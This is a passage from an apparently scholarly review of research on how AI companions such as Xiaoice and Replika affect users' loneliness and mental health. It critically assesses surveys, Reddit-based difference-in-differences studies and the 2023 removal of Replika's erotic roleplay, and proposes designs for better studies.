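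The developers responded to the scandals with what Li called "an enormous filter system". It kept the bot away from certain subjects, particularly sex and politics, and Li said it made the bot "dumber". This was also a withdrawal, because users kept the companion but lost part of what they valued in it. Many long-term fans felt betrayed and complained that the change had damaged their relationships with Xiaoice. Ming Xuan collected a long list of complaints from a fan group on QQ. One user felt the company had used them as "tools to make her smart" and begged the company not to take her away.

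These complaints are real outcomes, and they are enough to refute a forecast that no long-term user would mind the filter. But we can't tell from them how many people read the same replies and weren't bothered, so forecasts that 5% or 60% of long-term users would be distressed are both compatible with everything on record.

A usable study of the WeChat removal would have needed to measure the same people before and after it, and to include those who never came back. It would also have needed a comparison group, and here Xiaoice had an advantage, because it ran on dozens of platforms. Researchers could have compared WeChat users with people who used the bot on Weibo, assuming it was undisturbed there at the time, through a difference-in-differences estimate. This takes the change in the affected group and subtracts the change in the comparison group:

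(WeChat after − WeChat before) − (Weibo after − Weibo before).

If average loneliness on a four-point scale had risen from 2.4 to 2.7 among WeChat users and from 2.4 to 2.5 among Weibo users, the estimated effect of the removal would be 0.2 points. This estimate assumes that loneliness would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the removal. Researchers could have made that assumption more plausible by showing that loneliness had changed by similar amounts in both groups in earlier months.

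Xiaoice's presence on several platforms would also have complicated the study. A WeChat user who missed Xiaoice could look for it on Weibo or talk to it through a smart speaker, as Ming Xuan did at home. The study would then have estimated the effect of losing one way to reach the companion, which is probably smaller than the effect of losing the companion altogether. And if upset WeChat users had moved to Weibo, they would have joined the comparison group.

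The filter is harder to study because there is no obvious group of users it didn't affect. Researchers could have compared people whose conversations had often been sexual with people who mostly talked about work or music, assuming the filter restricted the first group more. They would have needed the conversations and the date the filter began to affect them. Sixth Tone gives no date, and there may not be a single one if the developers tightened the filter gradually.

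Xiaoice began letting people design their own virtual partners in August 2020. A trial of virtual boyfriends with a fixed end date would have been a useful natural experiment, but whether one took place that year is unconfirmed.

### Who has the records

No public study appears to have followed long-term Xiaoice users and measured loneliness, depression or regret, though smaller studies may exist in Chinese-language journals. Such a study could have used Xiaoice's own records. The system stored conversations and a profile of every active user, and it triggered a comforting routine in more than 50 million sessions after detecting extreme distress. Microsoft held this data until it spun off Xiaoice in July 2020. Li ran the new company, which took over the service, and Microsoft kept a stake in it. It is unclear how the two companies divided the older logs.

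Li told Sixth Tone that users' emotions were screened without human involvement and that nobody inside or outside the company could access the records. If that is true, the records would be of little use to researchers. But Zhou and colleagues had analysed logs, printed long private conversations and checked with the people behind the record sessions that they were human. So at least in 2018, staff could read what users wrote and contact them afterwards, which is most of what a follow-up survey requires.

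The chance of one has since shrunk. X Eva, Xiaoice's companion app, announced that it would end all services on 30 November 2025 because of a change in business strategy, according to a Chinese press report in the OECD's *AI Companion Apps Face Regulatory Crackdown and User Backlash in China and US* (2025). The app has since closed. Restrictions on AI companions took effect in China some months later, on 15 July 2026, according to Fu's *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026). Other products built on Xiaoice's technology may still be running.

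Even without the logs, researchers can still ask former users whether they are glad they started using Xiaoice. But users' memories of how lonely they were in 2016 will be unreliable, so it is probably too late to measure how they changed.

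## What studies of Replika users have measured

Researchers have published far more about Replika's users than about Xiaoice's, partly because many Replika users gather on Reddit and Facebook, where anyone can recruit them. Replika launched in 2017, so by late 2026 its first users could have been talking to it for nine years. Most studies, though, questioned people once or followed them for about three months.

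### Interviews with early users

One of the earliest surveys, *User Experiences of Social Support From Companion Chatbots in Everyday Contexts* (2020), collected answers from 66 users in spring 2019. It asked what they liked about interacting with their Replika and whether it had affected them in any way. The first question invited only positive answers, though the second was neutral.

For *My chatbot companion* (2021), Marita Skjuve and colleagues interviewed 18 people who had already become friends with their Replika. The friendships typically began with curiosity and superficial talk, and grew closer as users came to trust the chatbot and told it more about themselves. This roughly fits social penetration theory, which holds that people become close by gradually disclosing more. But the users described the beginning from memory, and the study left out people who quit before a friendship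 formed.

Skjuve, Følstad and colleagues (2022) then followed relationships as they developed, interviewing 25 new users over 12 weeks for *A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships*. The relationships again formed gradually, but their paths varied considerably, and technical faults or unpredictable events could set them back. *A Qualitative Exploration of Human–Chatbot Relationship Development* (2025), the doctoral thesis that brings this work together, adds a questionnaire study of 28 new users and finds four patterns in how their self-disclosure developed. The two groups overlap, so together they include fewer than 53 people.

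A researcher could use these interviews as a rough check on a simulator. If every simulated user confided in the companion at the same steady pace for 12 weeks, the simulator would be missing the variation that real users showed. But 25 people are too few to show how common each pattern is.

Brandtzaeg, Skjuve and Følstad (2022), in *My AI Friend*, interviewed 19 people in 2020 about what friendship with Replika meant to them and how it compared with human friendship. They recruited from a three-month study, probably the study of new users above, which had interviews every four weeks and a questionnaire every 14 days. Participants understood the friendship much as they did a human one, except that it could revolve around their own needs. At least two had already ended the relationship, which is useful because most studies recruit only current users. The app ran on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at the time,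 so the participants' comparisons with human friends are now out of date.

Other researchers looked for harm. *Too human and not human enough* (2022) analyses users' accounts of becoming emotionally dependent on Replika, and argues that the features that help people can also hurt them, in ways that resemble a dysfunctional human relationship. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) objects that such evidence is anecdotal. People with mental health problems may be more likely to install the app, or something else may cause both their problems and their use of it. This objection seems right, and it applies equally to the accounts of benefit.

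### A survey of 1,006 students

Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger survey in late 2021, reported in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*. They emailed people picked at random from a list of app users, and 1,006 adult students who had used Replika for more than a month took part. Each received a $20 gift card for answering 40 to 60 minutes of questions. The survey included scales of loneliness and perceived social support, and 13 open questions about the students' lives, their beliefs about Replika and what they thought it had done for them.

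On the loneliness scale, 90% of the students counted as lonely and 43% as severely or very severely lonely. Maples and colleagues compare the 90% with 53% for American students, but that figure comes from another survey, which may have measured loneliness differently. 90% of the students also reported medium to high social support. This combination would be a good test for a simulator, because one that relied on the stereotype of the isolated chatbot user could predict the loneliness correctly but wrongly predict that most of these students had little social support.

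The researchers sorted the open answers into four kinds of benefit. About half the students valued Replika as a friend or someone to talk to, 18% described something like therapy, and 24% described positive changes in how they acted or thought. Thirty students reported that Replika had kept them from suicide. Some students reported several benefits, and 37% reported none.

Few students complained. One felt dependent on Replika for their mental health, two disliked its sexual conversations, and five thought paid upgrades might make its support unaffordable. Among the 976 students outside the group of 30, 23% said Replika had stimulated their relationships with people and 8% said it had displaced them. The other 69% reported neither, so these figures don't show that Replika helped three students for every one it harmed.

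The 30 reports about suicide have attracted the most attention. The students volunteered them, and a direct question might have produced more. One student said that Replika had almost certainly been the sole reason they hadn't taken their own life on at least one occasion. The students who made these reports were also more likely than the rest to report depression (23% against 6%).

But each student is claiming that they would have attempted suicide without Replika, which nobody can observe. The app also referred anyone who used certain words about suicide to a crisis line, so human help may have contributed. The paper describes the outcome as halted suicidal ideation in its abstract but as prevented suicide attempts in its results. And a survey can't reach anyone who died, so it can't show how often the app failed.

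The students also answered only once, after at least a month with Replika, so there are no loneliness scores from before they installed it. Even if a simulator matched the 90%, 43% and 3% figures exactly, that would not show whether it can forecast a change.

### Closeness and expected mourning

De Freitas and colleagues compared users' relationships with Replika to their other relationships. For the first study, they recruited 101 users from four Replika forums on Reddit. The participants had a mean age of 31, 23% were female, and 37% saw Replika as their partner. Each rated eight relationships in random order: with a stranger, an acquaintance, a colleague, a close friend, a close family member, a favourite brand, a favourite app, and Replika.

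Participants answered three questions about Replika and about everything it was compared with. They rated from 1 to 100 whether they could count on the other party when things went wrong, and how satisfied they were with the relationship. For closeness, they chose one of seven pictures of two circles with increasing overlap. On all three questions, Replika scored below a close family member but above everything else, including a close friend.

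According to the abstract, users feel closer to Replika than to their best human friend, but the survey asked about "your close friend", which is a slightly weaker comparison. The participants also felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as they did to apps and brands, so De Freitas and colleagues suggest that they may be more reclusive than most people. Replika could outrank a close friend because it is unusually good company or because the friendship is unusually distant. The friendship may also have become more distant after the person started using Replika, and a single survey can't show which came first.

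For the second study, which was about loss, De Freitas and colleagues recruited 120 users by posting the survey in Replika's official communities with help from its chief executive. These users were much older, with a mean age of 51.5, and 41.7% were female. Each imagined that seven things had ceased to exist, one at a time: Replika, a pet, a car, and a favourite app, brand, game character and voice assistant. They then rated how disappointed they would be and how much they would mourn.

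| Imagined loss | Expected mourning (out of 100) | Expected disappointment (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Pet | 74.8 | 81.4 |
| Replika | 64.0 | 74.9 |
| Favourite brand | 46.6 | 63.8 |

Participants expected to mourn Replika more than anything else on the list except a pet. Yet they expected to be no more disappointed by losing it than by losing their favourite app, which scored 75.4. So users seem to distinguish losing Replika from losing a useful product. The study had no question about losing a friend or relative, so it can't show whether participants expected to mourn Replika as they would a person.

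The 64.0 is itself a forecast. It records how much the 120 users thought they would mourn Replika if they lost it, and nobody later took it away to check. Users could have overestimated their grief, for example if they would install another companion and feel better within a week, or they could have underestimated how much they would miss Replika. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study misjudged how much they would approve of a relationship-seeking chatbot only a month later.

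If a simulator gives a rating of 64 for how much a user would mourn Replika, it has reproduced what users say about an imagined loss. To evaluate its forecast, a researcher would need to compare it with users' reactions to a real loss, such as those after Replika removed erotic roleplay in 2023.

### Two years of Reddit posts

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, tried to estimate Replika's effects on people over a longer period without asking them anything. They started with 47,923 posts by 10,643 people in the main Replika forum on Reddit, made between January 2023 and February 2025. They found 3,451 people whose posts included phrases showing that they used the app. These phrases all contained "my Replika" or "my Rep".

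The researchers took each person's first post or comment in any of seven Replika forums as the start of treatment. They collected everything the person wrote on Reddit in the year before and the year after that date. The three comparison groups came from forums about chatbots such as ChatGPT, forums about voice assistants such as Alexa, and two general forums about films and cute animals. Members of the general group had no start date, so the researchers assigned each of them a random one from a similar distribution.

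To make the groups comparable, Yuan and colleagues estimated each person's probability of belonging to the Replika group, called a propensity score, from their activity, vocabulary and signs of distress. They divided people into layers with similar scores and compared the groups within each layer, dropping layers with too few people and anyone with an extreme score. That left 1,984 Replika users, 57% of the original group. The results therefore describe the Replika users who most resembled other people on Reddit and leave out those who resembled them least, who may be the more interesting cases.

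The study gives two estimates for each measure. One is the average percentage difference between Replika users and similar people in the comparison group. The other is a difference-in-differences estimate from a regression of the form

y = βTP + γd + layer + error,

with the separate terms for T and P left out here for brevity. T is 1 for Replika users, P is 1 after the start date, and d is the day. The coefficient β shows how much more the measure rose among Replika users than in the comparison group. The table gives the percentage difference first and β, multiplied by 100, second. An asterisk marks a result that stayed statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

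| Measure | Against chatbot users | Against voice-assistant users | Against general users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +91.0* / +0.58* | +105.9* / +0.58* | +63.3* / +0.44* |
| Suicidal thoughts | +51.9* / +1.39* | +28.3* / +0.95* | +37.7* / +0.61* |
| Depression | +6.4* / +1.28* | −4.8 / +1.83* | +15.0* / +1.67* |
| Stress | +2.1 / +0.65* | −1.3 / +1.35* | +9.6* / +2.12* |
| Anxiety | +2.4 / +0.68* | −20.3* / +0.28 | +9.6 / +0.54* |
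| Emotional words | +11.2* / +0.27* | +13.0* / +0.23* | +5.5 / +0.30 |
| Pleasantness of grief words | +2.2* / +6.68* | +15.8* / +7.58* | +6.5* / −2.54 |
| Intensity of grief words | +3.5* / +4.70* | +17.7* / +6.02* | +7.7* / −2.91 |
| Interpersonal focus | +10.2* / +0.48* | +13.5* / +0.74* | +12.9* / +0.76* |
| References to time | +9.9* / +0.07 | +10.2* / +0.07 | +8.9* / +0.24* |
| Words about thinking and perceiving | +4.9* / −0.16 | +8.0* / −0.08 | +8.7* / +0.32* |
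| Lexical density and awareness | +3.9* / −0.12 | +2.9* / −0.55* | +3.2* / +0.42* |
| Words about social context | +0.8 / −0.23* | +3.7 / −0.28* | +1.3 / −0.18 |
| Reading difficulty | −5.5 / −8.05 | +4.6* / +149.28* | +2.7 / −20.04 |
| Words per sentence | −8.5* / −192.77* | −1.9 / −14.97* | +0.2 / −11.71 |
| Repeated words | +3.0 / −0.41 | +6.3 / +0.56 | +0.6 / +0.21 |
| Range of topics | −0.4 / −0.23* | −0.4* / −0.21* | −0.2 / +0.19* |
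| Replies per own post | −10.6 / −0.54* | −18.3* / −0.58* | +8.7* / +0.09 |
| Posting frequency | +17.7* / −30.23* | +33.0* / +49.66* | −3.0 / −12.79* |
| Active days | +24.2* / none | +22.1* / none | −2.9 / none |

Only loneliness, suicidal thoughts and interpersonal focus rose significantly on both estimates compared with all three groups. Other results often depended on the comparison group or the method. For example, anxiety was 20% lower than among voice-assistant users, and posting frequency compared with chatbot users rose on one estimate but fell on the other. The paper's text and table are also inconsistent in places, including on whether one result for emotional words is significant.

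Two of the paper's interpretations look doubtful. Its abstract reports "greater grief expression", but the grief measures are averages of how pleasant and how intense a person's grief-related words are. A higher pleasantness score would mean a more pleasant tone, which isn't the same as more grief. The paper also treats a higher reading score as clearer writing, although a higher score on its index means the text is harder to read.

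The finding on loneliness, a rise of 91% or 106%, needs the most care because the loneliness measure hardly changed among Replika users. Their average change was 0.03, compared with −0.43, −0.47 and −0.30 in the three comparison groups, so most of the gap comes from other people's posts becoming less lonely. The app may have held Replika users back if they would have improved in the same way without it, but it made almost no difference if they would have stayed as they were. The researchers checked that the groups had followed similar trends in the year before, but only by looking at smoothed curves, which is a fairly weak check.

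The absolute effects are also small. The loneliness measure is the share of a person's posts that a classifier labels as lonely, so a β of 0.58 presumably means about six more such posts per thousand. For suicidal thoughts, the estimates are 6 to 14 more posts per thousand. These increases could still matter a great deal if they reflect real distress.

### First posts and lonely language

The start date is a weak point because a person's first post about Replika is rarely their first use of it. In one of the paper's paraphrased examples, a person describes a year of companionship with a Replika called Angel. In another, someone who is lonely and short of money asks whether Replika could help and is worth paying for, and may not have started using it.

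If someone installed Replika six months before posting, they were already using it for half of the "before" year. Suppose the app immediately raised their share of lonely posts by 2 percentage points and kept it there. This would raise the average by 1 point in the year before the post and by 2 points in the year after, so the study would find an increase of only 1 point. For someone who had used Replika for more than a year before posting, it would find no increase.

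The study could also overstate the harm from using Replika. People may first post in a forum because something has gone wrong in their lives or with the app, and some may have joined to complain about the change of February 2023. Their posts would then become more distressed after that first post whether or not Replika had harmed them. The study also doesn't measure how long people kept using the app, so in the year after their first post they may have used it for one month or for all twelve.

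The other weak point is that Yuan and colleagues inferred well-being from the language of posts. They trained a classifier to detect loneliness, using labelled posts from a Reddit forum for lonely people. For depression, anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts, they used classifiers from earlier research that had been trained on similar forums. On average, the classifiers were right about 90% of the time on test data, but when what they detect is rare, most of the posts they flag can still be mistakes. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 posts express loneliness, and the classifier mislabels 10% of the lonely posts and 10% of the others. It will flag 9 of the 10 lonely posts and 99 of the other 990, so about 92% of the flagged posts will be mistakes.

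Such mistakes matter more because people wrote about different things before and after the start date. By definition, nobody in the Replika group had posted in a Replika forum before that date, and everyone did afterwards. The researchers collected people's entire timelines and don't mention removing these posts. Someone who writes that Replika keeps her company now that her friends have moved away may be doing better than she was a year earlier, but a classifier could easily label the post as lonely. These posts could also explain the rise in interpersonal focus, since people tend to refer to their Replika as "she" or "he".

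Repeating the analysis without posts from the Replika forums would help settle this. If people also sounded lonelier when discussing football or their jobs, the result would be much harder to attribute to the forum posts. Even then, a life event such as a breakup could have led someone both to install Replika and to write sadder posts. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out and that their study doesn't establish causality.

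The researchers also interviewed 18 American users of AI companions to help explain the results. Eleven listed Replika among the apps they used. A widower practiced what he wanted to say to a friend on a character like her, and found that it helped. One woman under 25 said Replika had taught her to stop rushing her decisions. She also said she no longer saw the need for friends, and that when she tried to put people first, she ended up in bed chatting to Replika.

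These accounts make it plausible that a companion could both comfort someone and leave them more isolated. But the interviewees weren't the people whose posts Yuan and colleagues analysed, so the interviews can't explain why those posts changed. The interviewees were also current users, so the interviews cover how relationships with a companion form and deepen but include little about how they end.

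### Length of follow-up and regret

The longest clearly dated follow-up of the same Replika users found by late 2026 covers the year of posts after each person's first one. The longest study in which researchers repeatedly asked Replika users about their well-being appears to be the five-month trial of Chinese students. Hedrih reports that the Replika group in that trial also had less social anxiety at each follow-up. *Before and After Lockdown* (Lopez Torres, 2023) may cover a longer period, but it's a qualitative study of how people come to see a relationship with an AI companion as authentic.

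*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* is a larger study of social chatbots in general that followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Greater use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation, but not on a broader measure of social connection. The same simulated forecast could therefore be right on one measure and wrong on the other, so anyone testing a simulator should choose the measure in advance.

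No study found by late 2026 asked Replika users, after several years, whether they were glad or sorry that they had started. The closest is the satisfaction question in De Freitas and colleagues' first study, which asked people about the relationship they were still in. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) used a survey of 204 people and 30 interviews, but it selected heavy users of Replika and ChatGPT, who may have started only weeks earlier.

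Many users are enthusiastic. PsyPost's *New study finds users are marrying and having virtual children with AI chatbots* quotes a 66-year-old man who calls his Replika his wife and feels he couldn't live happily without her. His commitment is a real outcome, and a simulator that couldn't produce anyone like him would be missing part of the population. But he describes how he feels while the relationship lasts. The people most likely to regret the years they spent are those who have left. Brandtzaeg and colleagues interviewed some former users, but asked them about the meaning of friendship.

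## Replika's removal of erotic roleplay in 2023

When 120 Replika users told De Freitas and colleagues how much they would mourn losing their companion, they still had it. In February 2023, Replika stopped engaging in sexual roleplay, and users actually lost part of their companion. Some had been with the same one for years.

### From the Italian order to the restoration

Erotic roleplay (ERP) was a feature for subscribers in which the companion replied to sexual messages with sexual messages of its own. The journalist Anna Tong reported in *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) that Replika had 2 million users in March 2023, of whom 250,000 paid. Kuyda told Tong that the company had never promised adult content. Artem Rodichev, Replika's former head of AI, said the company had put more emphasis on such content after realising that sex could bring in subscriptions.

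On Friday 3 February, Italy's data protection authority announced that it was barring Replika from using Italians' data, according to Reuters' *Italy bans U.S.-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data* (2023). The order, Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), is dated the day before. It took effect as soon as Luka, the company that runs Replika, received it, and gave Luka 20 days to explain what it had done to comply. The authority objected that the app asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and didn't block people who said they were underage. The order did not require Luka to remove erotic roleplay, in Italy or anywhere else.

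Luka removed erotic roleplay worldwide at about the same time. De Freitas and colleagues describe this as a response to the order, which carried a possible fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue. Kuyda denied any connection, and according to The Decoder's *Replika's chatbot dilemma shows why people shouldn't trust companies with their feelings*, she said work on the filter had begun long before. The timing makes her denial hard to believe entirely. But the dispute matters little for estimating the effect on users, because on either account nothing in their own lives caused the change.

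Luka removed erotic roleplay without warning users. When they made a sexual advance, the companion replied with a line such as "Let's do something we're both comfortable with." In the Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?*, researcher Areli Rocha describes the replies as corporate-sounding scripts, some with a legal tone. Users told one another that nonsexual affection sometimes triggered the filter. Free users, who had never had erotic roleplay, also said their companion's personality had changed. Luka may have adjusted the filter several times in the following weeks.

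Tong interviewed Travis Butterworth, a 47-year-old leatherworker who had been with his Replika, Lily Rose, for three years and had designated her his wife in the app. He called her "a shell of her former self" and said the worst part was the isolation, because he couldn't tell anyone around him that he was grieving. On Reddit, moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. While looking for explanations online, Butterworth met a woman mourning her own chatbot, and the two began texting and roleplaying with each other. A simulator that predicted only that he would become sadder would have missed this new friendship.

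Some other users had wanted the sexual content gone. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) analyses reviews of Replika on the Google Play store, where people had complained about unwanted sexual advances since the app's release. These complaints peaked at just under 3% of reviews when male avatars began sending erotic selfies and fell significantly after Luka restricted ERP.

Late on Friday 24 March, seven weeks after the Italian announcement, Kuyda let anyone who had signed up before 1 February switch back to the earlier version, as Tong reported in a second article. Newer users could not, though Kuyda promised a separate app for romance. Butterworth switched Lily Rose back at three the next morning and found it wonderful. But he also began to worry that the developers would neglect the old version, so his situation was not the same as it had been in January.

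### Two months of Reddit posts

De Freitas and colleagues' third study measured the reaction on Reddit. The researchers downloaded 12,793 archived posts by 3,784 users, covering January and February 2023, from forums with "replika" in their names. They counted posts from 3 February onward as after the update. They used one classifier, trained on 198 million tweets, to label each post positive, negative or neutral, and a second to detect anger, sadness, fear, disgust, surprise and joy.

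The table gives their counts, with the percentages worked out from the daily averages.

| | 1 January to 2 February | 3 to 28 February |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in total | 3,072 | 9,721 |
| Posts per day | 93.1 | 373.9 |
| Negative posts per day | 22.9 (25%) | 140.9 (38%) |
| Positive posts per day | 24.0 (26%) | 60.1 (16%) |

Before the update, negative and positive posts were about equally common. Afterwards there were more than twice as many negative ones, and the forums were four times as busy. The daily share of negative posts stayed significantly above its earlier level until the end of February, except on the 25th. Sadness became the most common emotion at 43 posts a day, though not by a statistically clear margin over surprise, fear or anger.

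Joyful posts also increased, which the researchers had not expected. On closer inspection, these were mainly jokes, ways round the filter, expressions of loyalty and memories of the companion as it used to be. The classifier had mislabelled some of them. Even if a simulator had correctly forecast more joyful posts in February, that would not have meant users were happier.

Perhaps people post more complaints every February, or after every update. To test the first possibility, De Freitas and colleagues used the same weeks of 2022 as a comparison. The daily share of negative posts rose by 0.11 in 2023 and fell by 0.01 in 2022, so the difference-in-differences is

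0.11 − (−0.01) = 0.12,

or 12 percentage points. For the second possibility, they used an update called Ask Replika, released on 15 June 2023. The negative share fell by 0.04 around that date, which gives a difference of 0.15. The share of positive posts fell by 0.13 relative to 2022 and by about 0.12 relative to the June update. (The paper prints 0.15 for the last of these, but its own components don't give that figure.)

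These comparisons make a seasonal explanation unlikely. The June comparison is weaker because the forums may still have been recovering from February, in which case negativity would have been falling regardless of what Luka released. Neither comparison accounts for the Italian order, which became news on the day the researchers used to split the posts. An angry post about the regulator would therefore count as a negative post after the update.

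The size of the increase also depends on how one measures it. The same team later published a larger study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, which also covers ChatGPT's change of model in August 2025. Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026) reports that the negative share of Replika posts in that study rose from 13% to 38%. The first study found the same share after the update but about twice the share before it. Infobae's *Por qué las actualizaciones de chatbots emocionales pueden tener impacto en la salud mental* (2026) reports that the later study used a language model to classify the posts and covered 30 days on each side of the update. Those differences probably account for most of the discrepancy. A simulator that forecast a rise of 13 points would be almost exactly right by the first study but would capture only half the rise found in the second.

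Standardised effects are also easy to misread. El Cronista's *¿Se puede extrañar a una inteligencia artificial?* gives the later study's effect on sadness among Replika users as d = 2.67, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Psychologists usually call 0.8 large. But the first study's unit of analysis was a day on Reddit, not a person. The average of several hundred posts varies much less from day to day than people vary from one another, so a modest change can produce a very large d. If the later study worked the same way, its 2.67 is not comparable with the d from a simulation of individual users.

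Two of the researchers read 100 posts that the first study's classifier had labelled as sad. They judged that 65 explicitly expressed sadness, 60 linked it to changes in the person's Replika, and 40 linked it to the total loss of their Replika. The classifier was therefore wrong or too inclusive about a third of the time, but almost all the explicit sadness concerned the update. If the same proportions held for all 43 posts labelled as sad each day, about 17 would have described a total loss, or under 5% of all posts. Some posts labelled as angry or afraid may also have expressed a loss.

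### From four mental-health posts to 63

The paper's most serious finding is a rise in posts about mental health. De Freitas and colleagues searched the posts for phrases such as "PTSD", "I want to die" and "I feel alone", and found 4 posts before the update and 63 after it. As a share of all posts, these rose fivefold, from 0.13% to 0.65%. The number per day rose twentyfold, from about 0.12 in the 33 days before the update to 2.4 in the 26 days after it.

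Both calculations are correct. The fivefold figure is lower because it allows for people posting four times as much on the forums, but the twentyfold figure might be the better guide to how much distress a moderator had to deal with. A few more or fewer posts in January would change either figure a lot. With 2 posts before the update instead of 4, the daily number would have risen fortyfold, and with 6 it would have risen about thirteenfold.

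The study counts posts, so it doesn't measure the proportion of users whose mental health got worse, which a forecaster would want to know. The 63 posts came from at most 63 people, or 1.7% of the 3,784 who posted during the two months, and from fewer if some people wrote more than one. An unknown number of Replika's 250,000 subscribers may also have suffered without writing about it on Reddit.

The rise in mental-health posts could even have happened without anyone's mental health changing. Suppose 50 of the people who read the forum are depressed throughout January and February. In January, 2 of them mention it. In February, after the forum fills with threads about grief and moderators urge people to seek help, 20 do. Mental-health posts have risen tenfold, although the same 50 people are depressed. This probably doesn't explain the whole rise, given what people said about the cause of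 their distress, but counting posts can't rule it out. Following the people who posted in both months would have partly solved this problem.

In a second check, the researchers read 100 posts related to serious effects such as depression. These must have come from a wider search, since their dictionary had flagged only 67. Only 34 of the 100 explicitly mentioned mental health struggles, which shows how rough the measure is. In 32 of the 100, people blamed changes in their Replika, and in 24 they blamed its loss in particular. As with sadness, people who said they were struggling nearly always blamed the update.

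Many people were also angry customers. Posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321, outnumbering mental-health posts by five to one after the update. Mourning and customer complaints were both common, though De Freitas told Infobae he was struck that people used the language of mourning rather than that of complaints. A good forecast of the event would have included the demands for refunds.

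### Imagining an update

The next two studies used random assignment, which the Reddit study lacked, but the updates were imaginary. For study 4, De Freitas and colleagues recruited 499 people online and kept the 320 who used companion apps. Most saw their companion as a friend and had no subscription. Each imagined that the company had updated the app that day. Some were told that the companion behaved exactly as before, and others that it had become cold and rejected their attempts to spend time with it. Half of each group also read that they could return to the original version.

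Participants then rated their agreement with statements about mourning, the value of the app, and whether the companion was still the same one. These are the average mourning scores out of 100:

| | No way back | Can return to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion turned cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

Coldness raised expected mourning by 42 points when the change couldn't be undone and by 23 points when it could. A lot of mourning therefore remained even though participants could supposedly undo the change whenever they liked. The option to return also raised mourning among people whose companion hadn't changed. The researchers suggest that the offer made these people suspect a hidden difference, which seems plausible.

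Study 5 tested whether an improvement could have a similar effect. Another 302 users imagined either no change, a companion that understood language better, or one that could talk to thousands more people at once. In the third case, the companion was talking to over 8,000 other users and was deeply in love with more than 600 of them. Mourning averaged 13.9 with no change, 21.4 with better language understanding, and 40.0 when the companion loved other users. Participants agreed that both updates made the companion more capable.

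De Freitas and colleagues explain these results by "identity discontinuity", the sense that the companion is no longer the one the user knew. Scores for it rose along with mourning (18.4, 45.7 and 57.2 in study 5). In each study's statistical analysis, this perception largely accounted for the update's effect on mourning. The explanation also fits February 2023, when several people wrote that their Replika had been lobotomised. But participants rated identity and mourning on the same page, and the researchers randomised only the update, so someone who expected to be upset may have been more inclined to say that the companion was a different one.

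The two experiments make it less likely that the events of 2023 were only about sex. Their results also suggest that restoring the original companion would relieve much of the mourning but not all of it, a forecast that could be checked against the actual restoration in March 2023. However, the posts in study 3 end on 28 February and the later study's 30-day period ends in early March, both before Kuyda's announcement. Posts from late March and April would show whether sadness fell when users got their companions back. A sharp fall among users who could restore them would be good evidence that the removal had caused the sadness.

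### Two claims about causation

De Freitas and colleagues say in their introduction that they provide causal evidence that a company's actions can harm users' mental health. They acknowledge study 3's "inability to establish causation" and offer study 4 as the remedy. Study 4 establishes that describing a cold companion makes people expect to mourn more, but it didn't change anyone's companion or measure anyone's mental health. The Reddit study has the real event and some signs of distress, and the experiments have random assignment, but together they are not equivalent to one study with all three.

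The paper seems too cautious about whether the removal caused an outpouring of anger and sadness on Reddit, and too confident about its effect on mental health. The first claim is hard to doubt. The reaction came at once, nothing like it had happened a year earlier, and most of the people whose sad posts the researchers read said what they were sad about. We usually believe people who say they are upset about their companion without demanding a control group. The claim about mental health needs more evidence, because a person can be furious or tearful for a week without becoming depressed, and because the forum's membership may have changed at the same time.

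Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, improved on this by comparing forums affected by 19 disruptions of AI companions with forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa during the same weeks. They estimated how far each measure jumped on the day of the disruption, relative to its earlier trend. For an average disruption, the odds that a post expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5%, with an interval from a fall of about 1% to a rise of 25%. This is much smaller than the fivefold increase, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because Do and colleagues averaged over milder events and used a classifier that can flag many ordinary posts, while the Replika study used a dictionary of rare phrases. They rated the Replika removal as high-risk on three of their four criteria, because it interrupted relationships, came without warning and offered no help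 with the transition.

### The cutoff of 1 February

Kuyda's offer of restoration created a second possible natural experiment. Someone who had signed up on 31 January could get ERP back, but someone who had signed up on 1 February could not. Researchers can sometimes use a rule like this in a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just on either side of a cutoff. If X is the date on which a person signed up, c is 1 February and Y is their loneliness some months later, the estimated effect of being offered restoration is

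(average Y as X approaches c from before) − (average Y as X approaches c from after).

A researcher would fit one line to the people who joined in the weeks before the cutoff and another to those who joined in the weeks after it, then measure the gap between the lines at 1 February. This design assumes that people on the two sides would have had similar outcomes under the same rule. That assumption is safer here than in many such studies, because Kuyda announced the date more than seven weeks after it had passed, so people couldn't have timed their sign-up to get onto the side they preferred.

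Not everyone who could switch back would have done so. Suppose 30% did, and the gap in loneliness at the cutoff was 0.03 points on a four-point scale. The effect on those who switched would then be 0.03 / 0.30 = 0.1 points, assuming the offer had no effect on those who didn't. Study 4 gives some reason to doubt this assumption, because even an unused option changed how people expected to feel.

The Italian order would also complicate the comparison, because it became news two days after the cutoff and people who joined during the publicity may have differed from those who joined in January. Some would have signed up knowing that ERP was gone. A researcher could include only people who joined within a day or two of 1 February, but there may be too few of them for a useful estimate, and only Luka has accurate sign-up dates.

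The main problem for forecasting long-term companionship is that users near the cutoff were new to Replika. A person who signed up on 31 January had been using it for 52 days when Kuyda made her announcement, and may have had only a few days of ERP before losing it. The design would estimate the effect of restoring ERP for users like this. Butterworth had joined about three years before the cutoff. Every user with an account that old could have ERP back, so there is no comparison group of similar users who weren't offered it. Extrapolating back to 2020 would assume that three years with a companion make no difference to how much someone needs ERP restored.

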